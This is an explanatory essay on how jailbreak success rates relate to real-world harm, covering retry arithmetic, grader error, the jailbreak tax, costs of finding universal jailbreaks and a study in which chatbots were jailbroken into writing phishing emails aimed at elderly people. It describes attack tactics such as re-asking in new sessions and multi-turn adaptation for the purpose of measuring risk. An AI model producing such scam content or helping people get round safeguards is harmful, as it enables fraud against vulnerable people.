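# From jailbreak success rates to estimates of real-world harm

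## What a jailbreak success rate measures and what a harm estimate needs

Some people ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for help with fraud, break-ins or weapons. Developers train the models to refuse these requests and put further checks around them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards, so that it answers a request it would normally refuse. Researchers test the safeguards by attacking them, and they usually publish the result as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests or attempts in a test that a grader marks as successful. The grader is sometimes a person and often another model.

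An attack success rate describes a model's replies to a list of test requests. Realised harm is damage that people or organisations have suffered, such as money lost from a bank account. Many steps lie between the two, and most of them do not depend on the model. Estimating harm from a success rate therefore requires other evidence about those steps.

### The safeguards

Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against harmful use. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, described three of them to Reuters (investigation reprinted in Carrier Management, 2025). Filters check the prompt before it reaches the model, the model is trained to refuse some requests, and a second set of filters checks the reply before it reaches the user. Developers often call these filters classifiers, which Anthropic describes as AI systems that run alongside the model to detect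 and block dangerous uses.

Other safeguards apply to the account rather than the single message. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who checks users' identities, bans those who keep sending suspicious requests and reports the worst cases to the police. The developer also pays people to report new jailbreaks and updates the model and its classifiers against them every day. Real arrangements look broadly similar. For GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, OpenAI lists refusals, classifiers and "offline detection and threat disruption", which means finding and stopping abusers outside the live conversation.

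The UK government, summarising two years of tests by its AI Security Institute, reported that the safeguards on every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. The most worrying kind of bypass is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain (each study sets its own threshold for "most"). Once someone shares one, others need only copy it. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's monitoring, where the account checks and the developer's own filters no longer apply and the only remaining safeguard is what the model learned in training.

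### How researchers compute the rate

A test needs a list of harmful requests, one or more jailbreaks, a model to attack and a grader. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, took 264 requests covering eleven kinds of harm and put them to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. An automated grader marked each reply as violating a written safety standard or not. Their attack success rate is a simple fraction:

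attack success rate = violating replies to jailbreak prompts ÷ all graded replies to jailbreak prompts

Across all kinds of harm, the models gave violating replies to 18.65% of the jailbroken requests and 11.08% of the plain ones, so the jailbreaks accounted for about 7.6 percentage points.

Many papers instead give the attacker several tries at each request and record a success if any of them works, so the denominator is the number of requests, not replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can raise the success rate. If each try has the same chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, that chance rises from 1% with one try to about 60% with 90, even though the jailbreak is no better.

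*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a jailbreak success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies what counts as success, which requests are of interest and under what conditions the attacker works. Even a perfect estimate of it would leave out most of what people mean by risk, which Maple and colleagues define as the likelihood of a hazardous outcome combined with its severity. A success rate doesn't measure severity, and it reflects the likelihood of only an early step towards the hazardous outcome.

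### A scam message, from request to loss

For example, Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, studied most of the steps between a chatbot writing a scam email and a victim falling for it. They sent 240 test requests to six models of that year, asking for messages that would deceive older people. Another model graded the replies, counting any that contained a scam message as a success, even with a disclaimer. GPT-5 and Claude were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one of the four kinds of prompt.

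Most jailbreak papers would stop once the chatbot had written the message. Heiding and Lermen went on to send scam emails to 108 older volunteers. Reuters reporters, who worked with them, had got several dozen emails from the chatbots and picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool someone. Twelve of the 268 emails sent led to a click on the link, each by a different person, which is about 4.5% of the emails but 11% of the volunteers. Heiding and Lermen describe these twelve people as "compromised", meaning only that they clicked. The link led to a page explaining the study, and nobody lost any money.

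Even as a click rate, the figure is hard to apply to real fraud. Picking the best nine emails probably raised it, but the volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, and Heiding and Lermen think this may have made them more cautious than usual.

For a real fraud to cause a loss, the victim must then hand over card details or send a payment, the bank must let the transaction through, and the money must not be recovered. According to the Reuters investigation, one of the volunteers who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had given his card details to a scammer posing as a delivery service the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the $200 charge. He lost no money, although the scam had succeeded up to that point.

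Multiplying twelve clicks by the average loss per fraud victim to estimate harm would be a mistake. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures in which Americans aged 60 and over reported nearly $4.9 billion in online fraud losses for 2024, from a little over 147,000 victims, or roughly $33,000 each. That average covers people who reported being victims of any sort of online fraud, and nobody knows how many clicks there were for each victim.

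Suppose the losses were known. There would still be the question of how much the model had added, since criminals were sending scam emails long before chatbots existed. The comparison point is the baseline: what the same person could achieve without the jailbroken model, using search engines, other models and existing tools. Uplift is the improvement over that baseline that the model gives. (Maple and colleagues also use the word "baseline", but for the model's replies to plain requests, which is a different thing.)

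The choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to add any harm. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 people received personalised phishing emails. The click rate was 12% for control emails and 54% for both emails written by human experts and fully automated AI emails. The AI therefore added 42 percentage points for a scammer who would otherwise have sent something like the control emails, but nothing, at least per email, for one who could write like the experts.

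The baseline should also include other models. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines uplift as the advantage that a strong, guarded model gives over a weaker one that complies with any request. By that definition, only hard tasks allow much uplift, because the weaker model can already do the easy ones, presumably including writing a short scam email.

### The calculation

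Expected harm is the average damage per year that a given kind of attack would cause. It is a product of four factors:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In symbols, this is N × A × P × D. Published risk models for AI misuse use much the same factors, including the one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025).

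An attempt here is a whole try at causing the harm, which is a much bigger unit than a single chatbot prompt. For scam email, it could be one message sent to one person. Then P is the chance that this person loses money, and D is the average loss when that happens. An analyst could also define an attempt as a campaign of ten thousand messages, with a much higher P and a larger D. Either definition works as long as all four factors use the same one.

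The harm that a model adds is a difference:

extra harm = (N × A × P × D with the model) − (N × A × P × D without the model)

This is the general form, and nothing in it requires the model to affect only one factor. But there is a simpler special case, which shows where a jailbreak enters. Suppose that the same people make the same number of attempts and do the same damage when they succeed, so that the model changes only P. Call the baseline chance of success P0 and the chance of success with usable help P1. Let s be the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, and let q be the chance that the output is usable once the attacker has got past them. An attempt can then go one of three ways:

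- With chance 1 − s the safeguards hold. The attacker falls back on other means and succeeds with chance P0.
- With chance s × (1 − q) the attacker gets an answer but cannot use it. The chance of success is again P0.
- With chance s × q the attacker gets usable help and succeeds with chance P1.

Adding these up gives the overall chance of success when the model is available:

P = (1 − s) × P0 + s × (1 − q) × P0 + s × q × P1 = P0 + s × q × (P1 − P0)

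Without the model the chance is P0. Subtracting it leaves s × q × (P1 − P0), and multiplying by the three factors that have not changed gives

extra harm = N × A × D × s × q × (P1 − P0)

Because the terms multiply, the estimate is zero if any one of them is zero, however high the others are. A jailbreak that works every time adds no harm if the attacker would have done just as well without it. Setting s and q to 1 gives N × A × D × (P1 − P0), the most harm the model could add if it had no safeguards and every answer were usable. A modest success rate can still matter when that maximum is high.

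Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks used in hacking that also measures more than the success rate. According to SecurityBrief UK, the score depends partly on how much capability the attacker gains and how broad that gain is, which makes it closer to P1 − P0 than to s.

Each term needs its own kind of evidence:

| Term | Meaning | For a scam email | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
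| s | chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards | the chatbot writes the message | Reading a reported success rate |
| q | chance that the output is usable | the message is fit to send | Checking whether the output would help an attacker |
| P0 | chance of success at the baseline | the victim loses money to a message written without the model | Comparing a jailbreak with what attackers already have |
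| P1 − P0 | uplift in the chance of success | the additional chance of a loss due to the model | Measuring the extra help in biology experiments; Measuring the extra help in hacking and fraud |
| N, A | attackers, and attempts per attacker per year | scammers, and messages each one sends | Estimating how many people try and how many follow through; Using developers' records of misuse |
| D | damage per success | money lost and not recovered | Tracing documented harm back to a model |

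The full product, with numbers in it, comes under "Combining the factors into an estimate".

### Why s is not the published rate

An attack success rate from a paper can't simply be used as s. The rate is the share of requests or replies in a test that count as successes, while s is the chance that an attacker gets the model to answer over the course of an attempt.

Real attackers can ask again after a refusal, which makes s higher than a single-try rate. Reuters found that this sometimes works. Grok refused to write a scam email, then wrote one a few minutes later when given the same request in a new session. A universal jailbreak shared online would raise s further, since its users would not need the skill of whoever found it.

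Account-level safeguards, by contrast, lower the chance of success. A researcher who sends harmful requests in bulk is often testing a model without identity checks or bans, whereas a scammer on a commercial service may lose the account long before the ninetieth attempt. The chance also varies between users. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. And if N counts everyone who runs a certain kind of scam, s must be an average that includes people who never use a chatbot, whose chance is zero.

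A harm estimate can also count usability twice or not at all. In the MLCommons benchmark, a reply can count as violating because it gives actionable help or, for most kinds of harm, because it endorses the harmful act, even if it contains nothing useful. The resulting rate is therefore weak evidence about q. Other graders require specific and convincing detail, so their rates already include part of q, and multiplying them by a separate estimate of usability would discount the same failures twice. For one type of attack, Nguyen and colleagues found a success rate of 96.0% with a grader that only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% with one that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Neither figure is s, and no standard correction would convert either into s.

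### Where the short formula fails

The derivation assumed that an unusable answer leaves the attacker no worse off. That is optimistic from the attacker's point of view. Somebody who trusts a wrong answer may waste weeks on it, or give up a method that would have worked. Write Pb for the chance of success after bad output, with Pb below P0. The change in the chance of success becomes

s × [q × (P1 − P0) − (1 − q) × (P0 − Pb)]

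The first part is the gain from good answers and the second is the loss from bad ones. When bad answers are common enough and set the attacker back enough, the whole expression is negative, and access to the jailbroken model lowers the attacker's chance of success. An attacker who can tell good output from bad avoids most of the loss, so the loss matters most for novices, who have no training in the field.

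The second assumption, that N, A and D stay the same, looks doubtful for fraud. In Heiding's experiment, AI-written and expert-written emails had the same 54% click rate. For a scammer who already writes as well as an expert, P1 therefore equals P0 if the later steps are unaffected, and the short formula gives zero extra harm. But a chatbot can write many more variations at almost no cost. If the scammer now sends five times as many emails, A rises fivefold and the general form gives a large increase. Murray and colleagues point out that models might also draw less skilled people into crime, which raises N, or help attackers extract larger ransoms, which raises D. When SaferAI, their organisation, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), all four factors contributed to the added risk and none stood out. The short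 formula is therefore best kept for cases where there is some reason to think the number of attempts and the damage would hardly change. In other cases the analyst has to use the full difference and estimate every factor both with and without the model.

Multiplying the average s by the average uplift can misstate the harm if the two are correlated across attackers. The people most able to get past safeguards may also need the least help, with a high s and a small P1 − P0, in which case the product of the averages would overstate the harm. It could understate the harm if an easily copied jailbreak spreads mainly among novices with a great deal to gain. Analysts can correct for this by running the calculation separately for each group of attackers and adding up the results, but they need evidence about each group, and the evidence is often thin even for all attackers combined.

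## Reading a reported success rate

To use a published success rate as evidence about s, the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, a reader needs to know how the researchers arrived at it. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

- Which requests did they test?
- How many tries did the attacker get at each request?
- Did they score every reply or only the best one?
- What skills, tools and access did they assume the attacker had?
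- Did they attack the product that customers use, or the bare model underneath it?

The answers can be hard to find. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from the released code.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that both rates estimate the same kind of quantity. In their example, a medical trial that compared three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one would not show which treatment was better, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, is that the test measures the quantity accurately. The requests have to be harmful by the standard the researchers say they are applying, and the grader has to recognise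 a success.

Their main example of the first problem is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one against the same model. The new jailbreak got 392 replies to each request, and the researchers scored the most promising of them. The older one got a single reply. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives at least one success 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but comparing these two rates isn't enough to show that.

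In a second example, Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries per request, but compared them with plain requests that got one try each. On Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more varied, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so their figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

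### Which requests

The 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' study came from categories that AI companies prohibit in their usage policies, but many were fairly innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Given these requests, the success rate of over 80% that Chu and colleagues reported for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is less alarming than it sounds.

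Other lists are much more demanding. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used 360 requests about weapons and hacking. Half of them ask for technical details that have little or no legitimate use, and two outside experts rated each of these for feasibility and potential harm. The experts agreed less about the chemistry and explosives requests, whose procedures often also have industrial or educational uses.

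A 50% success rate would have very different implications for harm on the first list than on the second. The relevant rate for a harm estimate is the one for requests that the attack in question would require. An average over fraud, profanity and explosives is hard to use for any of the three, because it depends on how many requests of each kind the researchers happened to include.

### How many tries, and which reply counted

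Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods against three small open-weight models on the same 50 harmful requests, varying the number of tries and the grader. Their graders were a trained classifier and the two from the previous section, the refusal-phrase check and a language model that scores how specific and convincing an answer is.

In a separate experiment, they used no jailbreak and sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 in its original wording, 100 times, at a default setting. With one try per request, none had succeeded according to any grader. With 100 tries, the share with at least one success was 100% for the refusal-phrase grader, 80% for the classifier and 50% for the language model. One of the researchers read through the replies and put the figure at roughly 42%, which they describe as an informal judgement. So even with the strictest grader, the same model given the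 same requests can have a success rate of 0% or 50%.

Rankings can change too. In the main experiment, one jailbreak method had a success rate of 64% on the model Vicuna, and another had 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed both methods up to five candidate replies per request, which was fewer than the first method had before and more than the second had. The first method's success rate fell to 16%, and the second's rose to 66%. The reply limit may not explain the whole reversal, because the change also reduced the number of separate searches the first method could run. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment to measure chance variation. The models are also small and mostly old, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current commercial systems.

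Scoring only the best reply to each request also magnifies grader errors. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed replies, and each request gets 50 independent attempts, the grader will mark about 39.5% of requests as successes even if every reply failed.

### The retry calculation

Suppose that a paper reports a 2% success rate per try and an attacker is willing to try 50 times. The retry formula from the previous section gives the chance of at least one success as

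1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

This is a useful first check on any low single-try rate, but it is easy to misuse because real tries are rarely independent or equally likely to succeed.

When some requests are harder than others, putting the average success rate per try, p, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n always overstates the share of requests that succeed within n tries, as long as the tries at any one request are independent. Suppose a tenth of the requests have a 20% chance per try and the rest have no chance. The average is 2% per try, so the formula gives 64% after 50 tries. The actual share is about 10%, because nearly all of the easy requests have succeeded by then and none of the hard ones have.

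Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of variation in practice. The average single-try rate stayed close to 20% at most of the settings they tested on Llama 2. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries was considerably higher at settings where more requests had some small chance of success.

Attackers who learn from refusals have the opposite effect, since their later tries are more likely to succeed than their first. A universal jailbreak also correlates the outcomes of different requests, since the requests may all fail at once when the developer blocks it.

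If an attack requires answers to ten different requests, and each has an independent 64% chance of success after 50 tries, all ten succeed only about 1% of the time. A universal jailbreak avoids most of that difficulty, so a moderate success rate from one reusable technique can be more worrying than a higher rate from scattered lucky tries.

Bans shorten the series. As an invented example, suppose that each failed try carries a 5% chance that the developer closes the account, and that the attacker does not open another. The attacker reaches the next try only after failing and escaping a ban, which has a chance of 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931. The chance of success within 50 tries is then

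0.02 × (1 + 0.931 + 0.931² + … + 0.931^49) ≈ 28%

which is less than half of the original 64%. Further tries would hardly help, because even with no limit on their number the chance only reaches 29%. An attacker can open a new account or switch to another company's model, but each of these takes some effort and may attract attention. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes this as a race between finding a vulnerable model and giving up or getting caught.

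Nguyen and colleagues recommend that papers report success rates at several numbers of tries instead of one. An analyst could then use the rate for the number of tries that seems realistic for a given attacker, without assuming that tries are independent, and account for bans separately.

### Which attacker and which version of the model

A test with old, fixed attacks can make a defence look much better than it is. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues of 12 defences whose originally reported attack success rates were near zero. When Nasr and colleagues designed attacks around each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. A near-zero rate may therefore be good evidence about people who copy a prompt from a forum but poor evidence about skilled attackers who adapt.

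Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, show how far the test procedure can move the figures for commercial models. They tested 15 models in two ways. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 prompts and gave one reply to each. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt over several messages, and the models faced 6,986 attacks between them, or roughly 466 each. Some of the results were as follows:

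| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

GPT-5.4 looks about as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5 in the single-turn test, but attacks on it succeed more than twice as often in the multi-turn test. The two Grok rows describe the same model with one setting changed, so a model's name alone doesn't identify what the researchers tested.

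Persistence probably explains only part of the difference between the columns. All three Amazon models in the study did better in the multi-turn test, which would be odd if that test had only added more tries at the same requests. Conley and Chang classify the two sets of prompts under different topics, so some of the gap may come from the requests themselves. The multi-turn rate is also calculated per attack, not per conversation, and there were about 4.8 attacks per conversation. The share of conversations in which at least one attack worked is closer to what an analyst needs for s, and it is probably higher than the reported rate.

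Other choices in the study raise the figures. Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would usually have, and they deliberately included prompts that tend to succeed. They warn against reading the rates as estimates of how often such failures happen in the real world. Cisco also sells AI security products, including the guardrails advertised in its *security in the ai world* (2025), so it has a commercial interest in showing that bare models need extra protection. That is a reason to look closely at the procedure, although it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

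### The 88% headline

In July 2026, The Next Web published *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), with another Cisco figure in the headline: attack success rates "hit 88%". According to the article, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation.

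The headline leaves all five questions open. It doesn't give the model, the number of requests or the standard for success. The closest match in Cisco's May study is 88.30%, for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. If the headline's figure came from there, it covers every topic in the multi-turn test, not just biology, and it isn't for any of the three chatbots in the article. The highest multi-turn rate for any OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model in that study was 73.35%, for Gemini 3 Pro.

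The May study is unlikely to have produced an 88% success rate for one model on one topic, because it used only five attacks for most combinations of model and topic. Five attacks can only give rates of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on up to 100%. The 88% might instead come from a separate test on biology. If so, a reader would need the details of that test before using the figure.

The article does report that the researchers succeeded at least once with each of the three chatbots. That is worth knowing, but it isn't a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise note that red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, can prove that a weakness exists without measuring how often it occurs. An analyst who used 0.88 as s in a biology estimate would be treating a number of uncertain origin as a measurement, and would still need to ask whether the information was correct or useful.

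### Cost and effort

Some researchers measure how much effort an attacker needs to get past a model's safeguards. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of two models, one that complies on the first try and one that complies only on the tenth. A test that allows ten tries gives both a success rate of 100%, although the second takes ten times the effort.

Effort here means the total computation an attack uses, including any other models that help write or grade the prompts. For one type of attack that needs little computation, the success rate after ten steps was 99% on the smallest version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 and nearly as high, 94%, on the largest. But reaching a 50% success rate took 2.8 times as much computation on the larger model. For a type of attack that needs more computation, it took 20 times as much. The measure works well for comparing models and attacks, but it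 is less informative about who would be deterred, since the attacks that need less computation took less than twenty seconds per request on a single graphics card.

Timm and colleagues, at the nonprofit FAR.AI, express the cost in dollars. They combined known components of jailbreaks into 1,500 candidates, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They tested these on commercial models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. With so many candidates, some would do well on a handful of requests by luck. To weed these out, Timm and colleagues started with eight requests per domain, retested the survivors on 24 new ones, and ran the remaining candidates on all 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

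These were the results for the newest models they tested, as of July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-chosen candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

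The technical report defines the $58 figure as the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one of the five domains. That definition is the one to use, although FAR.AI's announcement says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. Even the expert-chosen candidates included no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, so estimates of biological harm from that model should not use $58 as the cost of a jailbreak. For hacking alone, the cost was $24. The overall figure is higher because it counts a jailbreak only once even if it works in several domains.

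The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound for one way of searching. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they say can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Another method might find a jailbreak for less, or no jailbreak might exist. The dollar amounts assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. For anyone else, they indicate only which models are harder to break and by roughly how much. The automated graders missed nearly a quarter of the successes that human reviewers identified, so the number of working jailbreaks may be higher than the table shows.

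The UK AI Security Institute measures how hard a model is to jailbreak in hours of expert work. According to the UK government's summary of the institute's tests, the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Hours of expert work reflect skill better than dollars spent on automated queries do, since a novice may be unable to do in a month what a specialist does in an afternoon. But this measure depends heavily on who the experts are and what they already know about the model.

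Costs in dollars or hours help to set s for different groups of attackers, though they can't go into the formula directly. A cost of $58 would stop almost nobody who seriously intended to commit a crime. Most people acting alone would probably be stopped by a cost of $14,000, but a ransomware group that expected a large payment might be willing to pay it. Once someone shares or sells a universal jailbreak, s depends mostly on how many attackers hear about it and how long it works before the developer blocks it. Attackers can also choose the cheapest target, including weakly guarded open-weight models, so a high cost for one model does not imply a low s for attackers in general.

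## Checking whether the output would help an attacker

The harm formula includes q, the chance that the output is usable, because a jailbreak can produce an answer that isn't useful.

### How a useless reply counts as a success

A grader that only looks for refusal phrases will count a vague, incoherent or off-topic reply as a successful jailbreak. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the standards used in seven jailbreak studies, and a reply can meet any of them and still be wrong. Some of the studies only checked for a refusal or for a direct response to the request. Others checked whether the reply was harmful or broke a company's safety policy.

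Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, repeated an earlier paper's test of a jailbreak against GPT-4. The earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate and printed part of a reply that seemed to give instructions for making a bomb. Souly and colleagues read the replies from their own test in full and found most of them empty or incoherent. The replies they print contain no actionable information about explosives. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) similarly concluded that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, meaning that the model had made the content up.

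To catch such replies, Souly and colleagues built a test called StrongREJECT, which has 313 harmful requests and its own grader. A language model reads each reply, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A willing reply with no specific or convincing content scores 0, the same as a refusal. A reply with a 2 for specificity and a 4 for convincingness scores 0.5, although a refusal-phrase grader would count it as a full success.

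Souly and colleagues then paid five people to rate 1,361 replies from four models. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the refusal-phrase grader scored replies 0.48 higher on average than the human raters did. StrongREJECT and HarmBench, a classifier that another group had trained for the purpose, each scored them only 0.01 higher. The refusal-phrase grader also ranked the jailbreaks badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking correlated negatively with the human one (−0.39), so it tended to favour the jailbreaks that people rated lower.

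StrongREJECT still can't establish that an answer is correct, because a wrong answer can be both specific and convincing. Souly and colleagues chose requests that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. That made the replies easier to check, but the test gives little information about hard tasks, where mistakes are more difficult to spot and a model could help an attacker most.

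### How much accuracy a jailbreak costs

Souly and colleagues suspected that the jailbreaks themselves were making the answers worse. To separate this effect from the model's reluctance to answer, they ran two experiments in which the model had no reason to refuse. In the first, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model whose developer had removed its safety training. In the second, they applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and sent those to GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks best at getting ordinary models to answer tended to lower the quality of the answers more.

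An attacker can try several jailbreaks on the same request instead of relying on an average one. When Souly and colleagues picked the highest-scoring jailbreak separately for each request, the average scores on three ordinary models were between 0.95 and 0.99. A real attacker would probably do slightly worse because they wouldn't have a grader to pick out the best answer.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided graders' opinions altogether by using questions with known answers. They took maths problems and multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, trained or instructed models to refuse those subjects, and then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

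jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy leaves out refusals, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers an attacker gets. The tax is therefore much closer to q than an ordinary success rate is.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, originally solved about 94% of a set of school maths problems. The most damaging jailbreak cut that accuracy by 91%, to roughly 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and how often a jailbreak got an answer was not clearly related to how good the answers were.

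Nikolić and colleagues also tested the safety training that Claude 3.5 Haiku already had, by rewording maths problems to mention topics such as bombs and drug smuggling. Two jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. On one reworded problem, a jailbroken model explained its working in detail but made a mistake partway through and answered 7 instead of 20 kilograms. A grader that rewards specific and convincing text could easily have passed that reply.

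More recent evidence suggests that the tax is much lower for the best models. Nikolić and colleagues had found that larger versions of Llama 3.1 lost about as much performance as smaller ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology questions. They found that more capable models lost less, with an average loss of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. Part of the reason is that many jailbreaks make the request harder to read, and the more capable models read it correctly more often.

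Even 7.7% may overstate the loss for a well-prepared attacker, because the jailbreak that worked best against Anthropic's deployed classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's performance by just 2%. A percentage loss can also be misleading when the model starts with a high score. With an average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 still outscored Sonnet 4.5 without one on all five sets of questions.

The tax may not be zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak, which is harder to do without an answer key. They also used harmless questions in place of harmful ones and tested only one company's models. The loss seems to grow with the amount of reasoning a task needs. Averaged over all the models, it was 12.0% on the set that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on the set that needed the most. In a preliminary test on a task the model had to carry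 out by itself over many steps, the average loss was 40%, even for a version of Opus 4.6 built not to refuse.

A small loss per question can become a large one over a long task. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, the original model gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the whole procedure succeeds 60% of the time. An 8% tax on each step lowers the chance of success to 87.4% per step and 26% for the whole procedure, so the tax on the complete task is about 57%. An attacker who notices mistakes along the way would do better.

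These results can go into the harm formula by writing

q = u × (1 − t)

where u is the chance that the model would give a usable answer if it had no safeguards, and t is the jailbreak tax on the same task. Most of the debate has been about t, but q is also low if the model doesn't know how to do the task in the first place.

### Harmful tone and correct content

In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested that knowledge separately from any jailbreak. They used technical handbooks and underground forums to write factual questions about illegal drugs, weapons and financial fraud, then put the questions directly to four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They asked each multiple-choice question three times, with the options in a different order each time. The models answered correctly all three times on 48% to 58% of the questions, depending on the subject.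 The models' written answers contained only about a quarter of the expected key terms.

The models got at least one of the three right for 82% to 84% of the questions, which Yan and colleagues interpret as a sign of considerable hidden knowledge. But someone guessing among four options would get at least one of three right 58% of the time, so a model that reliably knew 55% of the answers and guessed the rest would reach about 81%. Most of the apparent hidden knowledge could be luck, and an attacker who asked three times would still have to work out which answer was right.

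The scores are probably out of date. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the newer models in the study, got all three right for 67% to 70% of the questions, and current models are much stronger. Some of the "correct" answers may also be wrong, given their source.

Yan and colleagues then tested the graders. They replaced the real facts in 50 harmful answers with false ones, but kept the malicious tone. They combined five published grading methods with the same four models, which gave 20 graders. Of these, 11 still marked at least 90% of the altered answers as successful jailbreaks. One grader marked none, so this kind of failure is avoidable.

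One model can invent an answer, and a poor grader model can approve it because it sounds criminal. Yan and colleagues call this a hallucination loop. It is especially misleading when an automated attack uses the grader's verdicts to improve, since each round may select for menacing language instead of accuracy. The success rate can then rise without any increase in q.

### Correcting a success rate for grader error

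One way to reduce these false successes is to have other graders review them. Franco (2026) did this in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* for attacks on three Anthropic models, including Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Five other models reviewed the replies that a first grader had marked as successes, and Franco kept only those that at least four judged harmful. This left 3,217 of 6,840 apparent successes, or about 47%. The share kept ranged from 15.5% to 93.8% depending on the target and the type of attack, so no single correction would work for all of them. The second review also couldn't recover successes that the first grader had missed.

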